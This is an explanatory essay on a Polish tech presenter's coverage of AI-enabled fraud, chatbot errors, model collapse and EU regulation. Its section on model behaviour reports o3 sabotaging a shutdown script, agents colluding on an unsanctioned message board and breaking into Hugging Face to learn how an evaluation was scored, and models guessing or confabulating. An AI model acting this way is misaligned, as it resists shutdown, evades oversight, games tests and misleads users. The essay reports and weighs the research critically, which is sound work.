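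NASK's disinformation team sent Meta 9,094 reports in 2025. Meta removed 40 per cent of the reported items, moderated 8 per cent, and rejected or ignored 52 per cent. XYZ reported a deepfake advertisement in which the businessman Sebastian Kulczyk appeared to promote an investment platform from XYZ's studio. When XYZ used the ordinary reporting button, Meta replied that the advertisement met its standards. Meta removed it quickly after XYZ messaged its staff directly, but most victims can't do that.

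The dispute has since moved to the courts and the government. InPost's founder, Rafał Brzoska, and his wife, Omenaa Mensah, sued Meta over advertisements that used their faces. In an interim ruling on 27 March 2026, the Warsaw Court of Appeal described Meta's role in advertising as "conscious, active and directed at generating financial gain", according to XYZ's *A Warsaw judgment with global implications for Meta’s advertising model*. The court kept an injunction protecting Mensah but lifted the part concerning Brzoska as too broad. XYZ discloses that the couple's fund is one of its investors.

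OECD's *Polish Data Protection Authority Investigates Meta Over AI-Generated Deepfake Scams* (2026) records that in August 2026 UODO opened an investigation into deepfake advertisements. The same month, the digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, asked the European Commission to fine Meta €250 million. He cited a CERT Polska study in which Meta had refused to remove 106 of 122 reported advertisements (Notes from Poland, 2026). Meta replied that it had removed 137,000 fraudulent advertisements in Poland in the year to June, most of them before anyone complained. Neither figure shows how much fraud gets through, because nobody outside Meta knows how many such advertisements ran.

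Fraudsters don't always need a deepfake, because they can use a stolen account to pose as someone the victim trusts. One Canadian lost C$40,000 after a hacker took over a former colleague's Facebook account and used it to recommend a cryptocurrency scheme. Poland's consumer authority, UOKiK, has charged Meta with possibly failing to give users effective ways to contact it, including when they lose an account (*No such number*, 2026).

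### Criminal chatbots and a disputed deposit

Chrobok's question-and-answer video also links to *The Dual-Use Dilemma of AI* (2025), a report by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The report covers language models that criminals sell or give away and that lack the refusals built into ordinary assistants. These models can write convincing fraudulent messages and simple malicious code, so they mostly help people who lack the language or programming skills to write their own. Clumsy Polish used to expose many foreign fraudsters, but it is now a much less useful warning sign.

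In August 2025, Chrobok covered a smaller fraud, which he thought might be the world's first attempt to use AI to keep a deposit. His description doesn't identify the case, but it may be one the Guardian reported that month, in which an Airbnb host in New York claimed more than £12,000 from a guest for damage. The guest noticed that a cracked table looked different in two of the host's photographs. Airbnb at first sided with the host, then apologised and refunded her. Tenants can protect themselves by filming the rooms when they arrive and when they leave, so that a landlord's photographs aren't the only evidence.

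### Grok and the ban on "nudification"

On 5 January 2026 Chrobok published a short about Grok, the chatbot built into Musk's platform X, under the question "Why should AI have some limits?" In his English version three days later, he joked that Grok had "decided to strip women", though users had asked for the pictures. *How can you protect yourself from deepnudes?* (2026), an episode of the podcast Do you really know?, describes how users found that Grok could produce a nude image from a photograph of someone clothed. The users chose their victims, using a tool that Grok's developer, xAI, had chosen to offer and that would comply with their requests.

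The scandal answers Chrobok's question fairly directly. A woman whose photograph is on X can't prevent this abuse by being careful, and reporting the image to the platform helps only after other people have seen it. If the model refuses the request, that particular image is never made. X announced restrictions on such editing within weeks, so limits were technically possible.

The EU has since made limits compulsory. Its ban on "nudification" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Regulators can now act against a company that offers such a tool without waiting for each victim to find the person who used it. They will find it harder to control software that people have already downloaded and run at home.

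## AI errors, model behaviour and regulation

AI can also do damage without anyone intending it, when a model gives a wrong answer and someone acts on it. Chrobok (2025) presented about fifteen minutes of AI failures in his March video, *AI-sceptycy vs reszta świata* ("AI-sceptics vs the rest of the world"). In the description, he teases sceptics as flat-earthers and tells them to bring up one of his examples whenever somebody tries to push another AI revolution on them.

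### The failures video

Chrobok starts with a Halloween parade that nobody had organised. On 31 October 2024 a crowd gathered for it in Dublin city centre because a website run from Pakistan had advertised it. Among the reports he links, Euronews said AI had invented the parade and put the crowd in the thousands, while the BBC put it in the hundreds. The site's creator told the Irish Times that the listing was a mistake. AI may have written the listing, but a person published it without checking that the parade existed.

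In June 2023 a New York judge fined the two lawyers discussed in the video, and their firm, $5,000 over a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and was told that it was, when he could have looked it up in a legal database in minutes. Asking the same model again is a poor check because whatever produced the first false answer can also produce a false confirmation.

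His evidence on mushrooms is weaker. He links an unverifiable, anonymous Reddit post about a family poisoned after using an AI-generated identification guide, and a 2023 Guardian article in which experts urged foragers to avoid such books on Amazon. The danger is plausible, though, because beginners who need such a guide can't spot its errors. By contrast, customers could see the mistake when McDonald's automated drive-through put bacon on their ice cream. McDonald's ended that experiment in 2024.

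Chrobok spends nearly half the time before his closing advice on products that disappointed people, rather than on false answers. Humane's AI Pin, a wearable assistant, sold badly and stopped working in February 2025. The longest chapter, at about three minutes, covers Apple's postponement of its Siri improvements until 2026. He also covers Manus, a Chinese agent whose invitation codes people were reselling for $1,000 or more, and a parody of it with a rude name.

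Chrobok states no thesis in the description, apart from the joke that AI is good for nothing. He most likely means that people should distrust the hype and check what AI tells them, while still using it. He advertises AI_devs on the same page, and one of his links is about an attempt to make a cycle route in Solihull safer with sensors. In June 2025 he covered a story about 700 Indian developers pretending to be an AI, and warned viewers that it sounded like clickbait because it partly was, a warning he would have had little reason to give if he really thought AI was useless.

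A list of failures can't show how often AI fails, and people have their own reasons for sharing such lists. *Gluing Pizza, Eating Rocks, and Counting Rs in Strawberry* (Sarkar, 2025) examines the social function of "stupid" AI answers and contrasts them with AI's successes in Go and protein folding. Chrobok's video also serves a social function by giving sceptics material for arguments, even if he is partly laughing at the sceptics.

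Similar errors kept appearing after he made the video. In July 2025 Chrobok made a short about a Springer Nature book on machine learning. The website Retraction Watch had checked 18 of the book's 46 citations and found that two-thirds of those didn't exist or contained substantial errors. Przemysław Biecek's *Epic Fails* (2026) describes a Polish poll on AI blunders in which the two cases with the most votes involved invented material.

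Biecek, an AI researcher, prefers to call false statements that a model presents as fact "confabulations" rather than the usual "hallucinations". In psychology, confabulation means filling gaps in one's memory with false details and believing them. He remarks that AI that confabulates is used to write government reports and justifications for tenders worth millions of złoty, which people who confabulate don't usually write.

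### Medical advice and guessing

On 15 August 2025 Chrobok published a short called "ChatGPT is NOT your doctor!", adding that this needed repeating until it stuck. It isn't clear which case prompted him. It may have been one that American doctors reported that month, in which a 60-year-old man replaced table salt with sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT. He spent three weeks in hospital with bromide poisoning. The doctors never saw his conversation, so they couldn't establish exactly what ChatGPT had told him.

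In January 2026 OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, a separate section for medical questions, and Chrobok joked that ChatGPT apparently had a second opinion on whether it was a doctor. According to CentrumXP's *ChatGPT lepszy od lekarza*, users can upload their medical records, but the service gives no diagnoses and encourages them to see a doctor. OpenAI developed it over two years with 260 doctors from 60 countries, and it doesn't train models on these chats. The service wasn't available in the European Economic Area at launch, so Chrobok's viewers in Poland couldn't yet use it.

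They could still ask ordinary ChatGPT. XYZ's *ChatGPT Health* reports that, by OpenAI's count, 230 million people a week ask it about health. Ligia Kornowska of Poland's AI in Health Coalition told XYZ that a ban would be extreme and unworkable. She would rather patients used validated medical algorithms under their own doctor's supervision.

Some doctors are more positive. In an interview for Harvard Gazette's *Should you ask ChatGPT for medical advice* (2026), Rodman, a physician at Harvard Medical School, considers chatbots a net good when people use them appropriately, and offers a traffic-light system for deciding when to ask one and when to go straight to a doctor. The article reports that about 32 per cent of adults have asked a chatbot for medical advice. A Polish team compared answers from ChatGPT and the Chinese model DeepSeek to questions about kidney stones, and concluded that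 a chatbot can be a patient's first step but shouldn't be the last (Wroclaw Medical University's *Kidney stones and AI*). None of this contradicts Chrobok's slogan, which leaves open whether someone may ask ChatGPT what a word in their test results means.

*Nie przekazuj AI swoich danych* ("Don't hand your data to AI"), on Poland's state patient portal, also urges caution. It rightly warns patients that AI tools can't replace medical staff and needn't keep medical confidentiality. But its claim that the GDPR doesn't apply to these tools is wrong as a general statement. Companies that offer chatbots to people in the EU have to follow the GDPR, although it gives patients less protection than a doctor's duty of confidentiality.

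A patient is in most danger when a model doesn't know something and answers anyway. Kalai and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that common tests reward this. On a question with four options, a blind guess earns a quarter of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Developers who train for high scores therefore produce models that guess.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions that a model may decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't get right. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis put the rate for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 59 per cent. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026), it reported rates of 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per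 cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon.

These rates count wrong answers as a share of the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, so Astra's 59 per cent doesn't mean that 59 per cent of its answers are false. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 questions out of 100. A model with a rate of 59 per cent gets about 24 of the other 40 wrong and declines to answer 16, while one with a rate of 4 per cent gets about two wrong and declines 38. A patient can rely far more on the second model's answers, even though both models know the same amount.

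Chrobok's warning therefore still holds in late 2026, particularly for OpenAI's models. Even a model that never guessed couldn't physically examine a patient. The test uses hard questions that models must answer from memory, but ChatGPT can search the web, so its answers to ordinary questions about common illnesses should be more reliable than these rates suggest.

### Model collapse

Errors may also build up when models are trained repeatedly on text generated by earlier models. The resulting loss of variety and accuracy is called model collapse. On 14 March 2025 Chrobok asked whether AI was heading for "habsburgizacja" and linked the Polish Wikipedia article on Charles II, the last Habsburg king of Spain, whose ancestors had married relatives for generations. The researcher Jathan Sadowski had coined the term "Habsburg AI" in 2023.

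Suppose a collection of 100 texts includes two about a rare illness. A model learns these proportions perfectly and writes 100 new texts, each with a 2 per cent chance of being about the illness. The chance that none of the new texts mentions it is about 13 per cent (0.98¹⁰⁰). A second model trained only on those texts would then learn nothing about the illness. If exactly one new text is about the illness, the chance that the next 100 texts include none rises to about 37 per cent (0.99¹⁰⁰).

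After enough rounds, the illness disappears in 98 per cent of cases and replaces everything else in the other 2 per cent. The Habsburg joke is a better analogy than it seems, because the same mathematics describes how a small, isolated population loses gene variants by chance.

The main paper Chrobok linked, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov and colleagues, 2024), showed this happening in a small language model. The researchers trained each generation of the model on text produced by the one before. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval architecture with a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails. When the researchers kept 10 per cent of the original human text in every round of training, the model got only slightly worse.

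A later paper, *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024), compared replacing the old data with synthetic data in each round to keeping the old data and adding synthetic data to it. In its simple mathematical model, replacement makes the error grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so after ten rounds it is ten times the initial error. If the data accumulate, the error grows as 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, and never exceeds about 1.64 times the initial error. In the rare-illness example, accumulation would keep the two original texts in the collection permanently.

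Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) are less optimistic in *Strong Model Collapse*. They found settings in which even one synthetic example per thousand stops a model from improving as its training set grows. Their result applies to synthetic data that differ systematically from real data, and developers try to avoid such differences by filtering and checking the data they use. Leading models have kept improving since 2024 while training on plenty of synthetic text. Chrobok's question was fair in March 2025, but collapse now looks like a risk of careless training rather than an inevitable outcome for AI in general.

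### Do models want to survive?

In "Machine Rebellion", a short from 29 May 2025, Chrobok said that we all want to survive and that AI models turn out to want this too. He tagged the short with OpenAI and its o3 model, so he was almost certainly describing an experiment that Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, had publicised a few days earlier.

Palisade gave models a series of basic maths problems and told them that the computer would shut down partway through. Three OpenAI models sometimes sabotaged the shutdown script even though the prompt asked them to allow the shutdown, according to Tom's Hardware's *Latest OpenAI models ‘sabotaged a shutdown mechanism’ despite commands to the contrary*. Tarita (2025) reports in *Leading AI models sometimes refuse to shut down when ordered* that o3 did so in seven of 100 runs with that request in the prompt.

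o3 did sabotage the shutdown, but a "wish to survive" is only one explanation. Another is that reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful results, taught o3 to get round anything that stops it from finishing a task, including a shutdown. Palisade itself suggested a similar explanation.

A third possibility is that the instructions were unclear, since the prompt called for both solving the problems and allowing the shutdown. Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind tested this in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). When they stated that the shutdown took priority over the remaining problems, the resistance disappeared.

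In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Palisade researchers Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish tested more models and found that some still interfered with shutdown despite clearer instructions. Resistance also depended on how strongly the prompt suggested self-preservation, for instance by telling the model that it would never run again. The models could have something like a survival drive, or they could be imitating the many stories in which a threatened machine fights back.

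A better test would threaten a model with shutdown when it had no work left to do, so that an unfinished task could not explain any resistance. Until someone finds reliable resistance under those conditions, Chrobok's wording is stronger than the o3 experiment supports.

In a much more serious incident in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The evaluation group METR investigated the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). It found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored, so this incident also seems to have had little to do with survival.

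METR could be wrong about this, because motives are hard to infer from what agents write and do. Its account is closer to an agent pursuing its task too far than to a machine rebellion. That is hardly more comforting, because an agent evidently does not need a survival motive to break into another company's systems.

In December 2025, Chrobok covered an experiment in which researchers had language models play Among Us with one another, a game where hidden impostors deceive the other players. Because deception is part of the game, the experiment shows what models can do rather than what they would do unprompted.

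Chrobok's 2026 Infoshare talk, "When AI Does whatever it wants", listed in the programme under "Tech Trends", sounds like his fullest treatment of these topics, but no recording or summary has surfaced. The talk also predates the Hugging Face attack by two months.

Searches also turn up no statement from him about superintelligence or human extinction. The closest is a link in the failures video to a post by AI Safety Memes, an X account that often warns of catastrophe. He listed the post among his sources on Apple and Manus, which doesn't mean he shares those fears.

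### European rules

Chrobok has said more about EU regulation than about extinction, though he mostly covers privacy and large platforms. His video on "Chat Control", the popular name for a 2022 proposal against child sexual abuse material, appeared in English on 21 December 2025. He opens the description with the claim that the EU will spy on all our conversations, then asks whether it really will and says many myths surround the proposal.

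End-to-end encryption makes scanning difficult because only the sender and the recipient can read a message. An app therefore has to check messages on the user's phone before encrypting them. Software can compare a picture with a list of known abuse images, but finding new ones requires an AI classifier, which makes mistakes. If a classifier wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 innocent pictures and people sent 100 million of them a day, there would be 100,000 false alarms daily.

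Chrobok seems critical of the Chat Control proposal. His links include a campaign against it, a statement by Signal and a judgment of the European Court of Human Rights against Russia over access to encrypted messages. But he also links to the proposal, and spends about two and a half minutes on a chapter called "Pros?", then twice as long on privacy. In a short dated the same day, he asked whether Chat Control was being cancelled, "at least for a while". His caution was sensible, because EU governments had agreed the previous month on a version without compulsory scanning.

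He sounds more positive about the Digital Markets Act, a law that requires the largest platforms to open up to competitors. In *What does the EU do well*, Chrobok (2025) reported from the Web Summit in Lisbon and linked to articles on how Apple and Google are making it easier to move between iPhone and Android. One article includes the EU's claim that this proves the law is working. The claim is plausible, but the companies may have had other reasons for the change, and the EU is not a neutral judge of its own law.

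He disclosed at the start of the description that the EU had invited him to Lisbon as Digital Ambassador. The European Commission's *DigitalEU Ambassadors* lists him among the content creators and journalists in the scheme. Ambassadors get access to the Commission's communication team and policy experts, but they don't speak on its behalf and receive no financial support through the role. It isn't clear who paid for the trip. Access alone can make a presenter friendlier, so his disclosure is useful to viewers. He had published the Chat Control video a week earlier, which suggests the role hasn't stopped him from questioning EU proposals.

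Chrobok made his sharpest comment on regulation in January 2026, in the short about Meta's income from fraudulent advertising. He contrasted that income with Meta's directors presenting safety as extremely important, and mocked the complaint that "all the big bad European Union ever does is SUFFOCATE innovation" (his capitals). He makes a good case that Meta is not a credible critic of regulation, but a small company could still find EU rules expensive for reasons unrelated to fraud.

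No comment by Chrobok on the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has been found. In his short on Grok's sexualised images, he asked why AI should have some limits, which suggests that he favours at least a few. It is unclear whether he thinks the AI Act sets the right ones or would want stricter rules for the most capable models.
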